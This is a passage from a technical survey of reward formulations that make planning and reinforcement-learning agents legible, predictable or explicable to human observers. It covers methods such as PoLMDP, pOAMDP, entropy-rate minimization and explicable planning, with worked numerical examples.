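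These examples also show why planners rarely use the observer term alone. In the block-stacking task where the observer doubts that the agent can handle an oddly shaped block R, picking up R has an action cost of 3 instead of 1 for an incapable agent. A capable agent shows its ability by picking up R and putting it down again, but if the reward depends only on the observer's belief, it may keep doing so indefinitely. In a similar traffic example from the 2020 paper, a driver who does not intend to yield to an oncoming car shows this by accelerating, and under a pure legibility reward he may not stop even if the car in front of him brakes.

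The distance reward alone can give the agent little incentive to finish. The softmax observer never becomes completely certain while the task is under way, so every step carries a penalty. Miura and Zilberstein observe that if the agent ends the task with a special action available only at its goal, the belief reaches certainty exactly when the task ends. But the penalties before then can shrink very fast. If the agent in the running example could repeat its left move forever with the same Q-values, the Euclidean distances would be 0.17, 0.03, 0.003 and so on, which add up to only 0.20, less than a third of the penalty for one step of complete doubt. The planner therefore still has to account for the task reward, either through the weighted average of the previous section or, as in the 2020 paper, through a limit on how much task value each action may give up.

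In all these cases, the planner computes the belief from the same observer model it optimises against. The examples show that the method produces the intended behaviour, but not what a pedestrian would conclude.

### PoLMDP: an observer without a memory

Tracking the belief makes the legible MDP expensive to solve. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, proposed a cheaper alternative, the *policy legible MDP* (PoLMDP). They first solve one ordinary MDP for each of N possible goals. An agent whose true goal is number n then receives the reward

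$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^*_n(s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp\bigl(\beta\,Q^*_m(s,a)\bigr)}.$$

This looks like the softmax policy, but the denominator sums over goals instead of actions. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and is high when taking action a in state s is worth much more for goal n than for the other goals. In the running example, it is 0.50 for going straight, 0.88 for going left and 0.12 for going right, the same as the observer's belief in A after one move.

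The formula doesn't depend on the past, so the planner can compute r_leg for every state and action and then solve an ordinary MDP with the original states, actions and transitions. For N goals, it solves N + 1 ordinary MDPs, and value iteration works for all of them. PoLMDP has no separate task term, and the Q-value in the numerator draws the agent to its goal.

Faria and colleagues relate their reward to the legible MDP. With the total variation distance, which equals 1 − b(θ\*) here, the observer term depends only on the observer's belief in the true goal. PoLMDP then replaces her accumulated belief with one computed from the current state and action alone. They justify this by noting that in an MDP the choice of action in a state does not depend on what came before. This holds for an agent whose goal is known, but the observer does not know the goal, so earlier moves are still evidence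 for her. After a second left move with the same Q-values, an observer who remembered the first would have a belief of 0.98 in A, while PoLMDP would again give 0.88.

This may matter less in practice than it seems. In Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment, a rule based only on the latest move matched people's ratings almost as well as the best model.

The choice of denominator also matters when one goal is further away than the other, which the symmetric running example does not show. Suppose goal B were six steps further away, so that every Q-value under B were 6 lower. The softmax observer's beliefs would not change, because she compares actions separately for each goal and the 6 cancels. The PoLMDP reward, however, would be 0.998 for straight, 0.9997 for left and 0.98 for right. An agent that is already much closer to its own goal than to any other thus earns almost the full reward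 whatever it does. PoLMDP rewards the agent for keeping away from other goals as well as for choosing moves that reveal its own. In Faria and colleagues' example maze, one of the shortest routes to B runs through A. The PoLMDP route is equally short but turns away from A as early as possible.

They compared PoLMDP with the legible MDP in simulated mazes of 40 to 5,625 cells, and in a 25 × 25 maze with 3 to 10 goals. For each configuration they drew 250 start-goal pairs and gave each method two hours per pair. PoLMDP solved every problem. The legible MDP failed on 4 to 13 percent of problems in mazes of up to 100 cells and on about 40 to 60 percent in most of the others. When the number of goals varied, the two methods produced similarly legible behaviour. Each scored slightly better on its own measure, but the differences were not significant.

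The speed result is clear, but the legibility result is narrower. To obtain equal samples, Faria and colleagues kept 100 problems per configuration and dropped the ones that had taken longest, so the comparison covers problems that were easier for the legible MDP. They also chose a maze in which each move has a 15 percent chance of failing and leaving the robot where it is, so that failures would not affect legibility. The simulations therefore do not test what happens when a failed move carries the robot towards the wrong goal, which is when an observer's memory of earlier moves would be most useful.

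Legible behaviour can also help a machine learner identify a goal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner infers a demonstrator's reward from its actions. Faria and colleagues gave such a learner examples from 10 × 10 mazes with six possible goals. When the examples came from randomly chosen states, the learner identified the goal in about 80 percent of trials after 5 PoLMDP examples, but needed 7 examples from an optimal policy to do as well. From about 12 examples on, there was little difference. When the examples formed one continuous route, PoLMDP's advantage was not significant. The test also favoured PoLMDP because the learner assumed that the demonstrator prefers actions with high Q-values, much as the legible reward does. In an online study, people also identified the goal more often from PoLMDP behaviour.

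Later work builds on the idea of scoring one action at a time. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* uses the PoLMDP reward for teams of agents. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) studies a robot that shares control with a person and has to guess her goal. It scores an action by taking the logarithm of the action's probability under the guessed goal and subtracting the same logarithm for the strongest competing goal. In the running example, this gives 2 for left, 0 for straight and −2 for right. With many goals the score is strict, because an action that is evidence against nine of ten rival goals still scores 0 if it is as likely under the tenth as under the guessed goal.

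### Adjusting a policy the agent already has

PoLMDP solves a new MDP to obtain the legible policy. Persiani and Hellström (2021), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, skip that step too. They start with a set of policies that an agent has already learned, one of which, π_R, it is now following. The observer considers them equally likely at first and tries to tell which one it is. Persiani and Hellström then correct the Q-values of π_R:

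$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi_R,s,a)=Q(\pi_R,s,a)+\lambda\,\log P^H(\pi_R\mid a,s).$$

Here P^H(π_R | a, s) is the probability that the assumed observer assigns to the true policy after seeing action a in state s, and λ (α in their notation) is the weight. They derive the added term from the cross-entropy between the agent's actual policy and the observer's guess. Since the agent knows its policy for certain, the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence at the start of this section, applied to an observer who has seen only one action.

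| Action | Q-value for A | Corrected, λ = 1 | Corrected, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | −4.69 | −5.39 |
| Left | −5 | −5.13 | −5.25 |
| Right | −7 | −9.13 | −11.25 |

In the running example, going straight is still the best action when λ = 1, but going left becomes better once λ exceeds about 1.8. The correction has little influence where the best action already distinguishes the agent's policy from the others, so it mainly changes behaviour in states where several policies would take the same action.

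The method is easy to add to an existing system, but the corrected Q-value combines future task reward with the legibility of the current action only. An agent using it would therefore not take an uninformative step now to reach a state where it could make its goal obvious, whereas an agent that solves a legible MDP or a PoLMDP might.

Persiani and Hellström first tested it on an empty 7 × 7 grid with goals in three corners and λ = 1. Under the ordinary policies, the agent heads for a wall next to its goal and follows it to the corner. Some walls lead to two goals, so an agent walking along one of them could be heading for either. Under the legible policies, the agent follows the wall that leads only to its own goal. For one of the goals, it instead walks through the middle of the grid to stay away from the other two.

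Their second test has no goal location. An agent controlled by a neural network moves through a tunnel with patches of four colours and collects reward on patches of its own colour, which the observer has to work out. On average, she gave the true policy a probability of 0.30 without the correction, 0.48 with λ = 1 and 0.51 with λ = 5. Guessing would give 0.25. The correction made the agent walk around patches of other colours, although the formula has no term for them. The share of the available reward that it picked up by accident on those patches fell from 0.29 to 0.14 with λ = 1. Very large values of λ made the agent worse at its own task.

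*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) restates the method and stresses that it is more general than earlier definitions of legibility, which need a place the agent is trying to reach. A correction based on policies also covers an agent that patrols or collects things forever.

### Information without an observer model

Every reward so far requires an assumption about how the observer reasons. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without one. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows the goal of the current episode, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone, on her task reward plus λ times the *mutual information* between her goal G and her action A in each state S. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It can be written as

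$$I(A;G\mid S)=\sum_g P(g)\sum_s p(s\mid g)\;D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_g(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\bigr),\qquad \pi_0(a\mid s)=\sum_g P(g)\,\pi_g(a\mid s).$$

The policy π_g describes how Alice acts when her goal is g. The policy π₀ averages these policies over the goals and describes how she seems to act to someone who does not know her goal. The more her policy for each goal differs from this average, the more her actions reveal about her goal.

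In the running example, an agent that followed the two softmax policies would reveal about 0.14 bits per move. An agent that always went left for A and right for B would reveal 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely goals. One that always went straight would reveal nothing. A negative λ rewards the agent for hiding its goal, as reversing the sign of a belief distance does.

If λ is positive, Alice receives a bonus at each step equal to λ times the KL divergence in that state. One part of her learning rule changes her action probabilities so that they reveal more in the present state, and the other steers her towards states where she can reveal more later. Persiani and Hellström's correction lacks the second part. Strouse and colleagues also give a version for observers who can see where Alice is but not what she does. It uses the information between goals and states, and to compute it,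 Alice has to count how often she visits each state under each goal.

Strouse and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with one goal in the top left corner and one in the top right. With a positive weight, Alice mostly moved sideways first, so her first step revealed the goal. With a negative weight, she went up as far as she could before turning. Both routes are equally short. They then froze her policy and trained Bob, a small neural network with a memory, to reach the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30 percent longer when Alice had been trained with the negative weight than with the positive one. When she had been trained without the information term, his time fell in between, closer to the positive-weight result.

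Bob learned to read Alice, which matters for interpreting this result. Mutual information is an upper limit on what an observer could infer from the actions if she knew exactly how the agent behaves under each goal. It does not measure whether the signals make sense. Strouse and colleagues note, for instance, that the open Alice may sometimes go up, as long as she does so for only one of the two goals. Going up is then a good signal to Bob, who has watched her for thousands of steps. A stranger who expects efficient movement would learn nothing from it, since up is a sensible direction for both corners. The method therefore suits observers who can train with the agent. For people who meet a robot for the first time, an observer model has the advantage of tying the signal to what they already expect.

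### Adding messages

Actions are sometimes a clumsy way to communicate. A car can slow down to show that it will yield, but it can also flash its headlights. Miura and Zilberstein model both in their *communicative OAMDP* (Com-OAMDP, 2024). At each step the agent chooses an action from 𝓐 and a message from a set 𝓜, which includes the option of staying silent. Messages do not affect the physical state, but they become part of the history from which the observer forms its belief. Sending a message may carry a penalty.

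In the simulations, the observer expects a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1 and silence with probability 0.5. In the maze where every goal is green or blue and square or round, two of the four messages are true of each goal and two are false. "Green" therefore has a probability of 0.2 if the agent is heading for a green goal and 0.05 if it is heading for a blue one, so hearing it multiplies the odds of a green goal against a blue one by 4. Silence has a probability of 0.5 for every goal, so it doesn't change the odds.

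Suppose that in the running example goal A is green and goal B is blue. If the agent goes straight and sends "green", the belief in A rises to 0.80 and the Euclidean distance falls to 0.28, and the agent stays on the best route. Going left without a message reduces the distance to 0.17 but loses one point of task reward. Going left and sending "green" raises the belief to 0.97. The best choice depends on the penalties for the message and the detour and on the weight λ, and Com-OAMDP accounts for all three in a single optimisation.

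Some information could not be conveyed by any detour. In another of their problems, a robot arm sorts food waste, diapers and bottles into three bins. The observer knows that the arm puts food in the compost, but not whether it has learned to put diapers in the trash rather than the compost, or bottles in recycling rather than the trash. These two unknowns give four possible types of arm. The arm also drops things in the wrong bin by accident, so when a diaper lands in the compost, the observer cannot tell a slip from a mistaken belief. If the arm announces the intended bin, she has a way to distinguish the two.

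The numbers 0.4 and 0.1 are assumptions. A person might trust a headlight signal much more than they imply, or might not understand it at all. Miura and Zilberstein leave this question to future user studies.

### Teammates who act on what they infer

In a team, legibility can pay off directly, because a partner who recognises the goal early can start helping early. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add a legibility bonus to the reward of agents that learn together. Instead of penalising the distance between the teammates' belief and the true goal at each step, they reward the agent for reducing it:

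$$\tilde r_{t-1}=r_{t-1}+\lambda\,\bigl[D_{KL}(t-1)-D_{KL}(t)\bigr],$$

where D_KL(t) is the divergence between the teammates' belief at time t and the truth. They write the divergence with the belief first and the truth second. Taken literally, that version is infinite as soon as a teammate gives any weight to a wrong goal, so the form −log b(θ\*) is the one to use in a calculation.

In the running example with λ = 1, a first left move earns a bonus of 0.57 (0.69 − 0.13, calculated before rounding), and a second earns 0.11. Without discounting, all but the first and last divergences cancel in the sum of the bonuses. The total depends only on how much the teammates have learned by the end, so the bonus itself gives the agent no reason to inform them early. That incentive has to come from the discount factor or from the task reward, which falls when a partner sets off in the wrong direction.

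The cancellation also limits how much an agent can gain by showing its goal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bonus cannot tempt the agent to walk in circles forever, provided that its teammates hold the same belief whenever it is in the same state, because the bonuses around a loop then add up to zero or less. Strictly, this argument works only without discounting. With γ < 1, if an agent informs its teammates and then confuses them again, the later loss counts for less than the earlier gain. The same-belief condition also fails when teammates have a memory, since they have seen more by the agent's second visit to a state than by its first.

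The main test is a 10 × 16 maze with four exits. A leader knows the correct exit, a follower has to infer it from the leader's movements, and both must reach it. Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70 percent of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to do so. As λ increased, its success rate rose to almost 100 percent and the time it needed fell by almost half. The team's overall score peaked at a smaller λ than legibility did.

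The follower in this maze updates its model of the leader after each episode, once it has seen which exit was correct. Like Bob, it can learn conventions that would puzzle an outsider. The second environment had continuous movement, six landmarks and a chain of three agents, in which the second watched the first and the third watched only the second. A neural network replaced Bayes' rule as the observer model, and adding the bonus to standard single-agent learning methods again improved the team's results. Liu and colleagues designed both environments to make goal recognition important, and they acknowledge not knowing how the method would perform elsewhere.

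## Rewards for being easy to anticipate (predictability)

Predictability, unlike legibility, assumes the observer already knows the goal. Researchers have measured it by the cost of the agent's path, by how well the start of a plan reveals the rest, by the number of wrong guesses an observer would make, and by entropy. These measures can favour quite different behaviour.

### Cheap paths

For Dragan and colleagues, the most predictable path is the cheapest one. Dragan and Srinivasa turn this into a score between 0 and 1:

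$$\text{Predictability}(\xi)=\exp(-C[\xi]).$$

In an MDP, the task reward plays the role of negative cost. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an agent can therefore maximise this kind of predictability by maximising its task reward, without an observer term. In the running example with goal A known, the agent goes straight.

This is reasonable for a reaching hand, which usually has one best path, but it fails when several paths are equally good. Suppose a robot has to cross an empty room to a cell four columns to the right and two rows down, moving one cell at a time. It has 15 shortest routes, and each gets the same score it would get if it were the only one. An observer who guesses one of the 15 at random will be wrong 14 times out of 15 on average.

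### Openings that give away the rest

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, take the competing routes into account. They define the *t-predictability* of a plan a₁, …, a_T as the probability that an observer who knows the goal G and the starting state S, and has seen the first t actions, correctly infers all the others:

$$\mathcal P_t=P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T\mid S,G,a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

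Their observer expects a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), which is the softmax rule applied to whole plans instead of single actions. If costs add up along the plan, the cost of the first t actions cancels, and

$$\mathcal P_t=\frac{\exp\bigl(-\beta\,c(\text{chosen remainder})\bigr)}{\sum_{\text{all remainders}}\exp\bigl(-\beta\,c(\text{remainder})\bigr)}.$$

The sum covers every way of finishing the task from the state the agent has reached. Suppose an efficient opening leaves three ways to finish, with costs of 10, 10 and 12. With β = 1, the observer guesses each of the cost-10 finishes with probability 1/(1 + 1 + e⁻²) = 0.47. If a less efficient opening leaves two ways to finish, with costs of 12 and 16, she guesses the lower-cost one with probability 0.98. The planner therefore prefers the less efficient opening, and would do so however high that opening's cost, because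 the cost cancels out of the probabilities, as long as the whole plan stayed within the allowed length.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. The 1-predictable plan begins at target 1 instead, after which 2, 3, 4, 5 is the natural order. Unlike a legible planner, which has a fixed goal to convey, this planner can also change the ending to one that is easier to convey. Similarly, in continuous motion, a robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one because it leaves less room for variation.

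With t = 0, the observer has seen nothing and the denominator is the same for every plan, so the most predictable plan is again the lowest-cost one. Larger values of t can make a plan's opening moves look strange. In one layout, the first move of the 2-predictable plan looks irrational because the planner assumes that the observer predicts only after the second move.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives a simpler score, inversely proportional to the number of possible completions. This score ignores the completions' costs, so in the numerical example a completion with cost 16 would count as much as one with cost 12, although the observer would hardly consider the costlier one.

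Summing over all completions is slow, so Fisac and colleagues also tried summing over only the few lowest-cost ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut produced the same plan as the exact calculation 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. When the plans differed, the shortcut's plan was on average 99 percent as predictable as the best one.

In an observer-aware MDP, each possible trajectory would have to be its own type. With four possible moves per step, a 15-step task has 4¹⁵ action sequences, more than a billion. Chance is also a problem because a single slip may change which actions the robot needs from then on, and a forecast that was right about everything except the slip counts as a failure.

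### Counting wrong guesses

Lepers and colleagues avoid both difficulties by asking for one guess at a time. In their predictable OAMDP (pOAMDP), the target variable ψ is the next action for *action predictability* and the next state for *state predictability*. The observer's beliefs about them in state s are

$$b_s(a)=\pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s),\qquad b_s(s')=\sum_a \pi_{\text{obs}}(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s'),$$

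where π_obs is the policy she expects from an agent that is only doing its task.

She bets on the most likely value, and if several tie for first place she picks one of them at random. The probability that she bets on ψ is therefore

$$\text{pred}(\psi\mid s)=\begin{cases}1/n & \text{if } \psi \text{ is one of the } n \text{ most likely values},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the agent's reward for a step in which the target turns out to be ψ is

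$$R_{\text{pred}}=\text{pred}(\psi\mid s)-1.$$

In the running example with goal A known and β = 1, action predictability gives these rewards:

| Action | Q-value | Observer's belief | Probability that she bets on it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | −5 | 0.26 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | −7 | 0.04 | 0 | −1 |

Going left was the most informative move when the observer did not know the goal. Now that she knows it, going left is penalized as much as going right, because she expects neither. If going left were also worth −4, she would guess between straight and left at random, and the agent would receive −0.5 for either.

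Only the ranking of the actions matters here. With β = 0.1, the observer's belief in "straight" would fall to 0.38, but she would still bet on it. Unlike legibility, action predictability therefore does not require the designer to know the rationality parameter. In their simulations, Lepers and colleagues leave out the softmax policy and let the observer choose at random among the actions that are optimal or within a small numerical tolerance of optimal.

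The reward also has a concrete meaning. Let E_t be 1 if the observer's guess at step t is wrong and 0 if it is right. Once the agent has made its move, the expected value of E_t is 1 − pred(ψ_t | s_t), which is the reward with its sign reversed. Without discounting, adding up the steps gives

$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t E_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t \bigl(1-\text{pred}(\psi_t\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr]=-\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t R_{\text{pred}}\Bigr]=-V^\pi(s_0).$$

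The result holds even when the errors depend on one another, because expected values still add. A policy with a value of −2.7 leads to an average of 2.7 wrong guesses per trip, and the optimal policy has the lowest average. With a discount factor, the same interpretation applies to a process that has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

The pOAMDP is also much easier to solve than an OAMDP. Because the observer knows the goal, her guess depends only on the current state, not on earlier moves. The reward therefore depends only on the current transition, as in any MDP, and the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. The planner can run value iteration once on the task to find what the observer would guess, and then again with R_pred as the reward.

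This simplicity comes from assuming that the observer never learns the agent's habits. If a robot always goes right before it goes down, a person may soon notice, but the modelled observer would keep guessing at random wherever the two moves tie.

### Corridors, walls and detours

Lepers and colleagues computed action-predictable policies for seven small mazes of corridors and empty rooms, in which every move succeeds. In a corridor, an agent on the shortest route has only one sensible move, so the observer always predicts it correctly. In most cells of a room, two moves are equally good, and each such tie adds an average of half a prediction error.

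The room with 15 shortest routes shows how the agent can reduce the expected number of prediction errors. If it first goes down twice, it makes two tied moves and then follows a wall where only one move is optimal, so the expected total is one error. If it first goes right four times, the expected total is two. An agent that chooses at random among the optimal moves averages 1.75. Under the computed policies, the agent likewise heads for the closer of the two walls that meet at the exit and walks along it.

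The same arithmetic can favour a detour, because an unexpected turn adds one full error but is worthwhile if it avoids more than two ties later. Compared with an agent that breaks ties at random, the predictable policy in one maze takes a corridor that lengthens the trip from 15 steps to 17 and lowers the expected number of errors from 2.9 to 1.5. In the largest maze, it takes 86 steps instead of 84 and lowers the expected number of errors from 10.5 to 2.7. Across all seven mazes, the total falls from 28.5 to 13.8. These totals come from the observer model that the planner optimises against, so they do not measure how often a person would guess wrong, which Lepers and colleagues measured separately in an experiment.

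Discounting can affect where the agent accepts uncertainty. In one maze, the agent can go through a corridor and then a room, or through a room and then a corridor. Without discounting it has no preference, but with discounting it takes the corridor first, because later errors count for less.

In a second set of problems, a robot carries water to fires that never go out, so the task has no end. Here too, the robot prefers a corridor to an open room, and it sometimes walks to a water source that isn't the closest. To reach a fire in the middle of a room, it may move into the fire's row or column early, after which only one direction makes sense.

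### Predicting the action or the result

If moves always succeed, someone who can predict the next action can usually predict the next state, and the two versions of the reward mostly produce the same policies. Lepers and colleagues built an eighth maze to show the difference between the two versions. Two corridors lead to the goal and take the same time on average, but one contains slippery cells, where a move has a 0.5 probability of carrying the agent two cells forward instead of one.

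The action-predictable agent has no preference between the corridors, since the best action is equally obvious in both. For the state-predictable agent, each slippery step adds half an error on average, because the observer cannot know whether the agent will travel one cell or two. This agent therefore takes the dry corridor, although in one cell it has to move against the observer's prediction to get there.

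State predictability suits tasks where a person has to keep out of a robot's way, because the person mainly needs to know where the robot will be. However, rewarding state predictability can also favour a policy that never reaches the goal.

Lepers and colleagues later applied both rewards to an observer who sees only part of the scene. Her guess then depends on what she has seen so far, so the planner has to track her belief again, and the problem is no longer an MDP over the original states. In a maze with only three visible cells, including the goal, the action-predictable agent goes through a visible cell early to show her which route it is on, even though it then has to cross an empty room.

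The state-predictable agent takes almost the same route but at one point steps back to a cell it has just left. The observer's softmax model allows for occasional random moves, so by then she considers it fairly likely that the agent has gone backwards at some point. Stepping back improves the agent's score by putting it where she expects it to be, but a person who did not hold that exact belief would probably find the extra step odd.

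### Low entropy instead of an observer model

All the measures so far assume that an observer expects the agent to act efficiently. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics Through Entropy Rate Minimization* drops that assumption and measures how varied the agent's movements are. Its method, Predictability-Aware RL (PARL), is for agents that learn by trial and error without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

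*Entropy* measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If P_π(s, s′) is the probability that an agent following policy π moves from s to s′, the uncertainty about its next state is

$$l^\pi(s)=-\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\log P_\pi(s,s').$$

The *entropy rate* h(π) is the long-run average of this quantity per step. PARL maximises the discounted task reward minus λ times the entropy rate.

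The implied observer has watched the agent long enough to know its transition probabilities. In the running example, an agent that always goes right has zero entropy if the move always succeeds, although it would surprise the pOAMDP's observer every time. Low entropy thus makes an agent easy to predict from past data, but not necessarily for someone seeing it for the first time.

A technical obstacle is that l^π(s) depends on the whole policy, whereas standard learning methods need a reward for each state and action. PARL replaces it with the uncertainty that remains once the action is known:

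$$e(s,a)=-\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\log T(s,a,s').$$

Let h_e(π) be the long-run average of e. It is never larger than h(π), because it leaves out the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose. For a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, the two are equal. Some deterministic policy π̂ minimises h_e, and for any other policy π,

$$h(\hat\pi)=h_e(\hat\pi)\le h_e(\pi)\le h(\pi).$$

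So π̂ minimises the true entropy rate as well, and it is enough to learn from e.

The guarantee covers only deterministic minimisers. In a world where every move succeeds, e is zero for all actions, so even an agent that moves at random gets a perfect score on this term. PARL would therefore have no reason to prefer corridors to rooms in the first seven mazes of Lepers and colleagues. Action predictability steers agents away from ambiguous choices, but PARL steers them away from uncertain surroundings, so in the eighth maze it would favour the dry corridor, as state predictability does.

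In one simulated grid, much of the floor is slippery and gives the robot a 35 percent chance of spinning in a random direction. Ordinary learning agents cross it, but PARL agents consistently go around. In another, moving obstacles block the way, and the agent can switch them off for a small loss of reward. PARL agents learn to do so, which makes both their surroundings and their own route more predictable.

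The driving results are harder to interpret. On a simulated highway, PARL agents slowed down and stopped overtaking, which other drivers would probably find easier to anticipate. In a roundabout, they drove at a constant high speed to get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. This lowers the entropy rate, but it may not reassure a driver who is waiting to enter. The reported entropy rates come from the prediction errors of each agent's own learned model, so they show that the behaviour is easier for a model to forecast, but not whether it is easier for a person to anticipate.

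*Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, applies the idea to several agents that plan their motion around one another. Most methods for this problem compute how each agent will respond to the others, and this computation can grow exponentially.

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, minimise the entropy of the action sequence instead of the state sequence. A neural network q learns to predict the agent's actions while the agent is learning its task, and the agent's reward becomes

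$$r^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\log q(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1}),$$

where z_t is a compressed description of the state at time t. The agent earns more when its action fits the pattern that the network has learned. Unlike e(s, a), this term can penalise random choices in a world where every move succeeds.

You et al. tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. The robots moved in more regular, repetitive cycles and coped better with noise and changes in body mass than robots trained with earlier methods. However, the network receives the state after the action as well as the state before it, so it measures how well someone could reconstruct an action in hindsight, which is easier than anticipating it. This suits the paper's main aim of robust control better than it suits an observer who has to predict the action before it happens.

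### Planning to be unpredictable

Some agents benefit from high entropy, such as a patrolling robot that should not let an intruder work out where it will be. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) looks for the policy with the most random paths among those that satisfy a task written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the exit and never enter the red zone". In *Unpredictable Planning Under Partial Observability*, Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019) instead constrain the expected total reward, for an agent that cannot fully observe its own state. They prove that an agent with perfect observations can randomise its paths at least as well as one with partial observations.

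These planners treat the task as a constraint, whereas PARL trades task reward against entropy. Even with the constraint, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent in a room waits with probability p at each step and otherwise leaves. The entropy of its departure time is about 4.7 bits for p = 0.9 and 8.1 bits for p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. But at p = 1, the agent never leaves and its behaviour is completely predictable, so no value of p maximises the entropy. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) instead maximises the entropy per step and requires the agent to satisfy the task with probability 1.

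PARL's substitute e(s, a) would not work for these planners. To be unpredictable, an agent has to randomise its choice of action, and e leaves out the uncertainty that comes from this randomness.

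## Rewards for looking purposeful (explicability), and conflicts among the three

An agent can look strange to an observer even when its behavior is easy to predict or its goal is obvious. Explicability is the extent to which the agent avoids looking strange. Researchers first measured it by how far the agent's plan departs from one the observer would expect, and later by how strongly the observer suspects that none of her explanations fits.

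### Distance from an expected plan

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. The car's sensing and steering may make this the best way to do it, but a passenger who credits the car with her own driving skills will find it reckless. The planner therefore uses two models, one of what the car can do and one of what the passenger thinks it can do. It looks for a plan π that minimises

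$$c(\pi)+\delta(\pi,\pi_H),$$

where c is the plan's cost, π_H is the plan that the passenger expects and δ is the distance between the two. The car cannot simply carry out π_H, which may be very expensive or beyond its abilities.

Kulkarni and colleagues combine three distances between two plans. The first compares their sets of actions, the second compares the links in which an action produces what the next action needs, and the third compares their states step by step. The action distance is 1 minus the ratio of shared actions to distinct actions across both plans. If an observer expects a car to signal left, turn left and park, but it turns, parks and only then signals, the action distance is 0 because it ignores order, while the state distance is above 0.

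To weight the three distances, the researchers asked people to label each action in sample plans as explicable or not. A plan's score is the share of its actions labeled explicable, and a regression predicts this score from the distances. The late signal would lower the car's score from 1 to 2/3. Because the score can rise and fall as a plan grows, the planner has to keep searching after it finds its first solution. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* keeps the same general form, measures the distance to the nearest plan that the observer would accept, and doesn't specify which distance to use.

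Miura and Zilberstein note that plan distance does not work well in the OAMDP. The main difficulty is that when outcomes are random, a policy has no single plan to compare. Even an agent that follows the expected policy exactly will usually deviate from any given plan, and would be penalised for bad luck. Averaging over many runs would not remove the problem, since two runs of the same policy also differ.

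### An agent the observer cannot explain

Sreedharan and colleagues replaced the distance with a belief. They add a special type θ₀ to the observer's list, which stands for the possibility that the agent is none of the things she has in mind. It may be on an unknown errand, or it may have broken down. Since she has no idea what such an agent would do, they model it as acting at random, which is what a softmax policy does when β = 0. Behaviour is explicable if her belief in this random type stays low, so in an OAMDP the observer term is

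$$R_{\text{obs}}(b)=-b(\theta_0).$$

This approach works even when outcomes are random, because the observer judges the agent by how probable its choices are. If the observer sees the actions and every type of agent slips equally often, the probabilities of the slips cancel in Bayes' rule, so slips don't count against the agent.

In the running example, the observer now considers A, B and the random type equally likely, with a probability of one third each. The random type chooses each of the three moves with probability 0.33. One observed move with β = 1 gives these beliefs:

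| Action | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in the random type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Left | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Right | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Without the random type, going left raised the belief in A to 0.88, while going straight kept it at 0.50. With the random type, the two moves give 0.41 and 0.40, so the legibility gain almost disappears. If the planner uses the Euclidean distance from certainty about A, going left is slightly worse than going straight (0.79 against 0.75), because the distance also counts the belief in the random type. With the KL divergence, going left is still better by 0.02.

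Moving left is strong evidence for A over B, but an agent heading for A moves left with probability 0.26, less than a random agent's 0.33. Each left move therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is random rather than heading for A by about 1.3. A second left move with the same Q-values would lower the belief in A to 0.37, while moving straight twice would raise it to 0.45.

Adding the random type can reverse the effect of the rationality parameter β. A larger β previously made a left move more convincing, but with the random type included, β = 2 lowers the belief in A after a left move to 0.26. This happens because an observer who expects good choices takes a wasteful one as a sign that she has misunderstood the agent.

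Equal priors make this observer unusually quick to suspect the random type. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that people give the random type a smaller prior than the others. If that prior is 0.01 and A and B share the rest, a left move still raises the belief in A to 0.86. Under the Euclidean distance, left loses its advantage over straight only when the prior on the random type reaches about 0.3. The size of the detour the planner will accept therefore depends heavily on this prior, which the designer has to choose.

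The older definition is a special case. Suppose the observer has one expected model besides the random one and judges only the complete plan. The random model gives every plan the same probability, so her belief in the random model depends only on how probable the plan is under the expected model. With a softmax over whole plans, that probability falls exponentially with the plan's extra cost over the best plan. This extra cost serves as the distance in the older definition.

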